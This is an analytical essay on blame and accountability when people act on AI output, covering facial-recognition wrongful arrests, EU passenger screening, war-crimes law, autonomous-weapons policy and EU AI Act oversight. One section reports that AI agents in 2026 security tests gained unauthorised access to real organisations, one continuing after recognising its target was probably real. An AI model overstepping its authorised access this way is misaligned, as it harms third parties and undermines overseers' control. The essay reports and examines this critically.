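In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The theft led to the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face-recognition match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The police sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police for a search. Face-recognition software converts a face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of faces in a database, and typically lists the closest matches with scores. The search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. The City of Detroit admits in its *Defendants’ Answer to Plaintiff’s First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the lead came without a confidence score or any alternative candidates.

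The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, describes what happened next. Detective Donald Bussa put Williams's current licence photo in a lineup with five others. The witness was a security consultant who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. Police had told her that their lead came from face recognition. She picked Williams, and Bussa asked for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate any of this. He also left out that the search had found Williams's expired licence photo but not his current one, which was a reason to doubt the match.

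Two officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, 15 months after the theft, and the police held him for about 30 hours. He was driving home from work outside Detroit when the theft took place, but Bussa never checked where he had been. The defendants denied most of these allegations, and the case ended before trial. But James Craig, the police chief at the time of the arrest, told a public hearing that Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

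If the complaint is accurate, Bussa deserved blame, because he had time to look for an alibi and chose what to tell the magistrate. But the complaint also alleges that the department, which Craig led, had never trained Bussa as a detective and had no policy on face recognition when it began using the software. Craig's criticism of Bussa may have been fair, but it was incomplete, and it drew attention to someone who had less power than Craig to change how Detroit used the software.

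Williams sued Bussa, the city and the police chief in 2021, but not DataWorks, which supplied the software to the police. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, Associated Press).

The city also changed its rules. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), a face recognition match and a lineup together are never enough for a warrant. The detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisory officials to approve the request. The search form must record the quality of the photo and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. The police must also review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get a warrant. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*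 adds that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

### "Investigative lead only"

Many police departments and vendors say that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead. The warning is sensible because a database of millions of faces will often contain somebody who looks like the suspect, whether or not the suspect is in it. It also makes the detective responsible for checking the match. Clearview AI, which sells a widely used search tool, includes the warning in its disclaimers, according to a brief by Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues in *State v. Tolbert*. They argue that a detective in that case omitted the warning and told a judge that the match was a positive identification.

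The disclaimer works like the manual in Matthias's account, which makes the operator responsible for any behaviour it describes. Because the disclaimer describes false matches, the vendor can blame the user for any wrongful arrest. The department can do the same if it has copied the warning into its own policy.

This division of labour is fair when the detective knows the rule and has the means to follow it. Bank records, phone records or a call to an employer can rule a suspect out, and none of them depends on the software. Some other checks, such as asking a witness to compare the photos, only look independent. If the software has picked somebody who resembles the thief, the witness will probably see the resemblance too. The ACLU calls this a rigged lineup. As with the flags in the targeting cell, a reviewer needs evidence that the system did not use.

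In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her from a lineup that followed a face-recognition search. In August 2025, a judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). Her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, which means enough evidence to reasonably believe that someone committed a crime. Detroit's new rules, however, would have required more evidence before the warrant.

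### Angela Lipps and other recent cases

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she said she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail, until her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been shopping in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective had compared the surveillance video with her driving-licence photo and social media accounts. This check repeated the facial recognition software's comparison without adding evidence of where she had been.

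Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said that his department did not use face recognition and "would not have allowed" it. The neighbouring West Fargo police, who had a Clearview licence, ran the search. But West Fargo said that Fargo had often asked to use its software, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that West Fargo officers saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, as Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* relays from Fox News. If so, West Fargo treated the match more cautiously than Fargo did, which makes it harder for Fargo to blame its neighbour.

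City and police officials admitted mistakes in the investigation in March 2026. Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September, seeking punitive damages from Heck personally. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

A ruling in Kentucky two months later may make it harder for detectives in such cases to avoid a trial. Alain Vizcay Osorio was working in Nebraska when somebody tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Police arrested him in January 2025 after Detective Ryan Kilmer relied on an AI match. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Kilmer's criminal complaint said he had found a police photo of Osorio with "investigative tools", compared it with the video and seen that the men matched. His department's policy did not allow an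 arrest on an AI match alone. The judge held that a detective may not delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead and has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges.

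In Reno, Nevada, an officer took more of the blame than he seems to have deserved. A casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several documents in his own name, so Richard Jager, a new police officer, phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility, but also that accepting such matches was the department's custom. Jager should have given more weight to the strong evidence against the match, but his sergeant heard about the same evidence and had more authority.

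The casino probably knew more about the system's mistakes than Jager did. Its security director said about 10 per cent of alerts were false, while a former guard said the figure was closer to half. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* also reports that a Reno detective concluded the arrest was wrongful and that someone ordered her not to write a report saying so.

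### Who paid

| Person arrested | Who relied on the match | Outcome of the lawsuit by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | A detective | The city paid $300,000 |
| Porcha Woodruff | The officer who prepared the warrant | A judge dismissed it |
| Jason Killinger | A new officer, after asking his sergeant | The casino settled; the claim against the city continued |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | A detective | Continuing |
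| Angela Lipps | A detective | Continuing |

No software vendor or individual officer is reported to have paid in any of these cases. Bloomington, Minnesota, also paid a man whom police wrongly arrested in 2021 and promised to change its procedures, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*. Governments usually pay in American police cases of all kinds. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid 99.98 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police.

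The detective is still likely to be a defendant. Since 1978, American courts have required victims who seek damages from a city under federal civil rights law to show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train officers caused the violation, not just that an employee committed it. Evidence against the detective is usually easier to find, so lawyers tend to sue both the detective and the city. The detective may therefore spend years accused of wrongdoing in a case that the city eventually pays to settle, which protects the detective's savings but not his or her reputation.

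### Passenger screening at European borders

Border officers often act on assessments that software and other staff made before the traveller arrived. Under a 2016 European Union directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit one or two days before a flight, and again when boarding closes. Software checks the data against databases, such as lists of wanted people, and against fixed criteria for suspicious travel patterns. Unit staff review each hit and decide whether to pass it to the police or customs, who may stop the passenger.

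An officer who receives a database match can compare the traveller's passport, date of birth and photograph with the record. If the match is with a travel pattern, she has much less to check. She can question the passenger and search a suitcase, but an empty suitcase doesn't show whether the criteria were any good, so she has to rely on the unit having reviewed the hit properly.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice cited European Commission figures showing that human reviewers had found at least five out of every six of the software's hits in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect. These reviewers therefore did much more than those who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender. The figure shows that people can reject most of a system's output if they have enough time and evidence, although it does not show whether the hits they passed on were right.

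The court upheld the directive but limited it. Countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria and keep records of their reviews. When a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review. One reason was that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, who could then not challenge the decision effectively. The ruling bans one use of the learning machines that Matthias thought society could not give up.

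Watchlists create a different problem, because an officer can confirm that a traveller is the person listed without knowing whether that person belongs on the list. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, because she was on the American no-fly list. An FBI agent had put her there by mistake. The form told agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, and he had done the opposite. He learned of his error only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. The officers at the airport could not have found the mistake, and blaming the agent alone would overlook whoever designed the form and the government, which resisted her lawsuit for years.

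### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Nobody approved the agents' individual actions, so there was no supervisor like the analyst. Blame could fall on the company that built the agent, the contractor that ran the test, or the agent itself.

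Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests in environments provided by Irregular, an Israeli contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic said that better checks and monitoring by either company could have prevented the incidents, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise to make the repairs, not an admission that Anthropic alone deserves blame or owes compensation.

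Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure at his firm, and said the models had not subverted the safeguards. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. According to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, OpenAI said that a misconfigured environment had let its models reach the internet, and Meta said it had learned of the problem from Irregular and was investigating. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told all four companies in late July, but that they informed the public separately, with Google last.

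The American publication Effort took a harsher view, saying that Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility", according to AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*. That seems right if the only alternative is to blame the AI agents. Anthropic largely excuses Claude on grounds of ignorance, since the models believed what they had been told. But it was Anthropic that told them, so the company cannot use the same excuse unless it had good reason to trust the contractor's set-up. Ignorance also does not excuse everything the models did. One continued after recognising that its target was probably real, and Anthropic said that another's behaviour fell short of ideal. If a machine cannot deserve blame, these failings are a reason to examine how Anthropic trained it.

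A configuration mistake is also a convenient explanation for everyone involved, because Irregular can fix it quickly and the developers can say that their models were not out of control. The evidence about the false instructions supports this explanation, but newspapers also blamed "human error" for Three Mile Island. If an employee made the mistake under time pressure, whoever set the schedule shares responsibility for it. None of the companies publicly named an employee to blame, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular.

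In August, Irregular would not say whether other clients had had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and will let its employees share confidential information with METR.

### Scapegoating compared with war

A police detective is more likely than a targeting analyst to face public blame, but also more likely to deserve it. Police had time to find Williams's alibi, unlike an analyst who must respond to an incoming missile. Extra time can therefore make blame fairer, and so reduce scapegoating, even when more people blame the supervisor.

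Lawsuits can also direct blame upwards. Williams's lawyers questioned city officials under oath and obtained internal documents, which let them argue that the department had failed to train its detectives. The families of people killed in Gaza or Minab have no comparable way to find out who set the rules. But evidence from a lawsuit can take years to reach the public. Craig's remark about sloppy work was public long before the settlement, and a detective's reputation may be damaged before the full record comes out.

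Review by a judge helps less than it seems. A magistrate who sees only the detective's summary is in much the same position as an analyst who sees only a flag. If the summary leaves out a weak lineup, the magistrate's approval gives the arrest more authority but no more evidence. The review does preserve what the detective wrote, which later gives an honest officer some protection, more than a misleading officer would have.

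Military secrecy hides junior staff as well as their superiors, whereas an arrest warrant names the officer who requested it. Border screening is closer to the military case, because travellers may never learn why an officer stopped them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the AI agents' intrusion, so without Anthropic's review they would have had nobody to blame.

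## What the law demands of supervisors, commanders and states

Robert Williams could sue Detroit over his wrongful arrest, but the family of a civilian killed in a foreign war usually has no such claim. Their main hope of holding an individual to account is a criminal trial. Criminal guilt depends on what the accused knew and intended, and after an AI-assisted strike, nobody may have known or intended enough to be guilty.

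### The mental element of war crimes

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The war crime closest to the analyst's case is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. She approved the man as a target because she believed he was a combatant, and a factual mistake is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The statute does not say that the mistake must be reasonable, so a careless analyst could use the same defence as a careful one, although judges might doubt that someone who barely glanced at the file believed anything about the man.

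Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, is enough to convict. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, held that the accused must have seen the result as almost inevitable, so awareness of a risk is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a broader view in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that a reckless attack on civilians can be a war crime but a negligent one cannot. Which standard applies could decide a case like Minab, where UN investigators concluded that American forces had acted recklessly. The ICC is unlikely to hear that case, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

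The Galić judges also required proof that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An analyst who knew that fewer than half of the system's flags were correct, as in the earlier illustration, could hardly rely on a flag alone. But if the vendor had told her only that the system classified 98.9 per cent of people correctly, her belief that a flagged person was a combatant would seem reasonable, and she could use the misleading figure as her defence.

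The officials who chose the system may know much more. If they know that 495 of every 1,395 approvals are wrong, they know that civilians will die, and a prosecutor could argue that this meets the "ordinary course of events" test. A partial precedent is the Yugoslav tribunal's 2007 conviction of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rockets fired at Zagreb in 1995. The rockets were too inaccurate at that range to hit particular targets in a city, and the judges treated his decision to use them as evidence that he was attacking civilians. Defence lawyers would reply that the ministry, unlike Martić, aimed every strike at someone it took for a combatant. No international court has ruled on whether the known error rate of targeting software can amount to intent.

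It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians nearby. Officers reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant on Lavender's list. If so, they expected those deaths and could not use a software error as an excuse. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the number was clearly excessive.

National military courts can also try lesser offences such as negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and commanders can impose penalties without a trial. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were firing at a hospital. It disciplined 16 people,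 including a general, without prosecuting anyone.

Lesser offences such as dereliction make it easier to punish carelessness, but they may also make scapegoating easier. Dereliction means failing to perform a duty, and the analyst's duties are written down. If she skipped a page, she may have committed an offence, while the official who gave her three minutes may have broken no rule.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

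Command responsibility lets a court convict a superior for subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if he had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them prosecuted. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the doctrine covers carelessness that the ordinary rules on intent leave out.

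The doctrine does not work for a machine because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A machine has no intent, so it cannot commit one, and its commander cannot hand it over for prosecution. Human approval does not solve this problem. If the analyst honestly took the man for a combatant, she committed no war crime, so her commander had no crime to prevent or punish. This is true even if he set the three-minute limit and should have known that civilians would die as a result. A prosecutor would have to charge him with a crime of his own, and would again need to prove intent and knowledge.

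Lawmakers could close this responsibility gap by making it a crime for a commander to keep using a system after he should have known that it was flagging civilians. ICC judges cannot create that crime themselves, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend crimes by analogy. Commanders can escape conviction even when their human troops committed crimes. ICC judges acquitted Bemba on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating his soldiers while they were in another country. A commander who cannot inspect a vendor's software might make a similar argument.

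### State responsibility and war torts

A state can break international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and it must make full reparation. Its armed forces' conduct on duty counts as its own, so nobody has to establish whether the analyst, the commander or the ministry was most at fault.

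The state must still have breached a legal duty before it has to pay. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In the three-minute case, the state probably breached the duty to verify unless the strike was urgent, because it could have given the analyst more time and evidence. In the hidden fault case, everyone took proper care, so there may be no breach and no duty to pay.

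Relatives also struggle to enforce the duty. States are usually immune from suit in other countries' courts, so a family depends on its own government to bring a claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Iran Air 655, and the two governments settled in 1996 without a judgment.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be accountable in tort for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons, whether or not an individual is guilty. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and the same act can also be a crime. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful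 attacks.

Only the later version clearly covers the hidden fault case. It would also give the ministry a financial reason to reduce the system's error rate and let relatives receive compensation without proving that the analyst did anything wrong. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and states have little reason to accept rules that let their enemies' citizens claim against them. Payment also would not satisfy people who want someone punished, so a ministry that had paid might still make the analyst a scapegoat.

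### Directive 3000.09

Criminal law seldom punishes mistakes, so the rules that armies follow before they strike matter a great deal. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Most new autonomous weapons need permission from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision do not need this permission if they target only objects.

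Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's phrase about "appropriate" human judgment without clarifying it. American diplomats had defended the phrase in a 2018 paper for UN talks, arguing that the right amount of human judgment varies between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew cannot study each incoming missile. But if "appropriate" can mean almost anything, an investigator cannot easily show that three minutes was too short.

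The directive is more precise about preparation. Trained operators must be able to understand the screens, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and the Department of Defense forbids regional commanders to use a weapon in ways that the weapon's testing and approval did not cover. These duties fall on people with more power than the analyst, so if those people neglected their duties, an inquiry could identify a breach above her level.

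Yet the directive probably does not apply to her software. It excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not normally cover a program that only recommends targets to a person. The main concern behind the directive was weapons that attack the wrong target, but a person given wrong information can make the same mistake with an ordinary missile.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. It makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties but doesn't say the same about foreign civilians. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially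 change an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that finds a fault would then have less power to act on it alone, and the government would bear more responsibility for leaving the system in use.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent deaths from friendly fire, including those caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. No revised directive is publicly known. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, a defence law from December 2025 requires the Pentagon to tell congressional defence committees about any waiver of the existing directive within 30 days. The Pentagon must also give the reason for the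 waiver and say how long it will last.

Military doctrine may change faster than the directive. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists saw the document, which, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The supervisor's job would then change from approving actions to stopping them. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be true of current practice even if the doctrine accurately describes future systems.

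### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles from a group of government experts. Under one of these, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle applies to the whole life of a weapon, from its design onwards.

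The principle rules out the excuse that the software decided. It does not specify which human is accountable, so a ministry that blamed the analyst for everything would not obviously violate it. The reference to the weapon's whole life gives the analyst some protection, because it implies that designers and buyers are accountable too. But the principles are not legally binding, and they concern weapons rather than software that advises people.

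Campaigners hoped for more from the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked governments to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement, partly because they feared that autonomous weapons would weaken accountability for unlawful killings. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had already settled elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it should be binding.

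The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the result, noting that in a UN vote the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

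About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), a Greek report. Majority support was not enough because the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating outside the convention. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

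### The EU's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 describes the supervisor's work in much more detail. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

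These rules address several of the analyst's complaints. For example, an organisation would break them if it gave her a button but no authority to use it. However, the rules set no minimum time for a review, and knowing about automation bias is of limited use to someone who has nothing to check the output against. In the drone simulations by Holbrook and colleagues, participants knew that the robot could be wrong and still deferred to it.

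When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and migration authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the bodies most likely to arrest or detain somebody over a false match. A second check also adds less protection than it seems to if both people look at the same pair of photographs. Detroit's settlement with Williams is better on this point because it requires independent evidence as well as approval by two officials. The Act does forbid European police to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person solely because of a match from recorded images.

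Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as policing and border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Although a European targeting analyst's mistakes are more likely to kill than those of a police officer who relies on a face match, only the officer will eventually have rights to training and support under the Act.

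### What the human is for

Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that laws often require a person to take part in a machine's decisions without specifying the person's role. Lawmakers tend to assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. But the combination can also have the weaknesses of both, and new ones can arise when control passes between them. The paper identifies nine roles that a human might have, five of which would make very different demands on the analyst.

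| Role of the human | What the analyst would need |
|---|---|
| Correct mistakes | Time, and evidence that the system did not use |
| Justify the decision | An understanding of why the system flagged the man |
| Respect the dignity of the person affected | Enough time to consider him as an individual |
| Slow the process down | Permission to delay a strike |
| Be accountable for the result | Only her name on the approval, if the ministry wants someone to blame |

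The last row shows why vague rules are dangerous for supervisors. If a rule requires only human approval, the easiest way for a ministry to comply is to give the analyst the role in that row and none of the others. The ministry can then tell the public that she was there to correct mistakes. The roles can also conflict, since a person whose job is to slow the process down will frustrate a commander who bought the software to speed it up.

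Article 14 states the human's role more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does. Under the article, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which mainly describes correcting mistakes. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could refer to any of the roles in the table. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state the role and then regulate the person and the machine as one system, with the training, information and working conditions that the role requires. A regulator who followed this advice would let the ministry count analysts' approval as a safeguard only after testing how many wrong flags they catch in three minutes.

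### Whether investigators could trace the machine's part

These rules can assign responsibility only if someone can find out afterwards what the system did. Witnesses discussed this on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, according to Military Times. She wanted militaries to test systems under realistic time pressure and to make decisions traceable throughout a system's life.

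Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, explained that tracing can be difficult because a small change in the input to a system that relies on statistical inference can produce a very different output. If the system is complex, it may also be hard to reconstruct afterwards how it arrived at a recommendation. An investigator might therefore need the exact data and software version from the day of the strike.

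Even a perfect record of the software could show only that the system flagged the man and that the analyst approved him 20 seconds later, not whether she would have approved him without the flag. Investigators could get some idea by comparing many of her decisions, or by giving other analysts the same file with and without the flag. At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, suggested that the Pentagon collect data from its operations to check how often AI-assisted targeting was accurate and whether errors had contributed to civilian deaths. That would reveal a high error rate that no inquiry into a single strike could detect.

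American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties and its investigations into them, but does not specifically require it to examine or report whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the reports include this information. The change would be simple, but the Pentagon would need staff and records to determine whether AI played a role.

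In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of the department's programme for reducing civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a committee of senior officials had stopped meeting. These failings make it harder to learn from strikes, though they did not cause any particular one.

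After the Minab strike, more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Six months later, witnesses at the hearing were still discussing the question without access to the Pentagon's findings. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch noted that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of governments. Outsiders may therefore learn that a military used an AI system long before they learn who relied on it and what that person could see.

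## Accepting responsibility in advance and holding organisations responsible

Some philosophers propose that someone accept responsibility for a strike in advance, so that nobody has to search for a responsible person if the strike proves wrongful. Others would hold the army, the ministry or the manufacturer responsible as an organisation, even if no single member deserves the blame.

### The moral gambit

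In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if someone first agrees to be morally responsible for everything it does, including what nobody intended or could predict. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes that nothing unforeseen will go wrong, but accepts the blame if it does, as an individual and not just as the holder of a rank.

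Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to make the gambit an informed one. An army should buy systems people can understand, test how predictable they are, and train the people who decide when to use them. It should also weigh the risks and benefits of each use, audit the weapons and correct mistakes.

They would allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, such as those that disable equipment. Someone who used the gambit with a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians may never be targets, and even enemy soldiers can expect not to be killed by accident.

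That rules out the analyst's case, because her approval of a flag leads to a lethal strike. A ministry could still adopt the idea and make every analyst sign a statement accepting responsibility for any civilian she approves as a target. Taddeo and Blanchard would object that acceptance has to be voluntary, so an army cannot order it or make it part of a job. A junior soldier can seldom choose freely, because her superiors may transfer her or write her a bad report if she declines. She also may not know the system's error rate, and she cannot change the three-minute limit. A commander or minister can find out the error rate and keep the system out of use, so his acceptance would mean much more.

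### After a lost gambit

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, argues that if an officer took the gambit and lost, his responsibility would be incomplete unless it had some consequence for his career, reputation or legal position. He doubts that the American military would impose one. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted it was a tragic mistake, and in December announced that it would punish nobody.

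Chomanski thinks the cause is structural. He cites a 2014 report in which Amnesty International explained that American commanders decide whether to prosecute their own troops and have little reason to pursue cases that might expose their own decisions. He also expects little outside pressure, because voters and most politicians know little about military operations and because only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

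The Kabul strike is one case and did not involve an autonomous weapon, but the lack of punishment fits what happened after the Vincennes and Patriot shootings. If armies usually excuse everyone, a signed acceptance of responsibility will seldom make much difference. It will matter when outside pressure forces an army to punish somebody, as it did Israel's after it killed the World Central Kitchen workers. The army could then cite the signature, and if a junior soldier had signed, the gambit would have created a scapegoat in advance.

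Chomanski also worries that if armies do enforce responsibility, officers could become too cautious. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, whom people blame for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. Henry Miller, who worked there in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

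There is less evidence that soldiers behave this way, and it comes mainly from United Nations peacekeepers, who seldom use force to protect civilians even when their mandate allows it. They may have other reasons for holding back, such as conflicting orders from their own governments. Still, fear of blame could plausibly affect the analyst. If she protected herself by rejecting half of the flags at random, as in the earlier illustration, she would spare half of the wrongly flagged people but also miss half of the combatants the system had found.

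### Taking responsibility at will

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) doubts that anyone can take on blame just by agreeing to it. He criticises a 2015 proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that resembles the gambit. They wanted a senior officer or politician to give a "blank check" as a condition of holding the post, accepting blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. They compared this to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it. The comparison is weak because the patient accepts a risk to his own body, while the officer accepts blame for a risk to people who never agreed to it.

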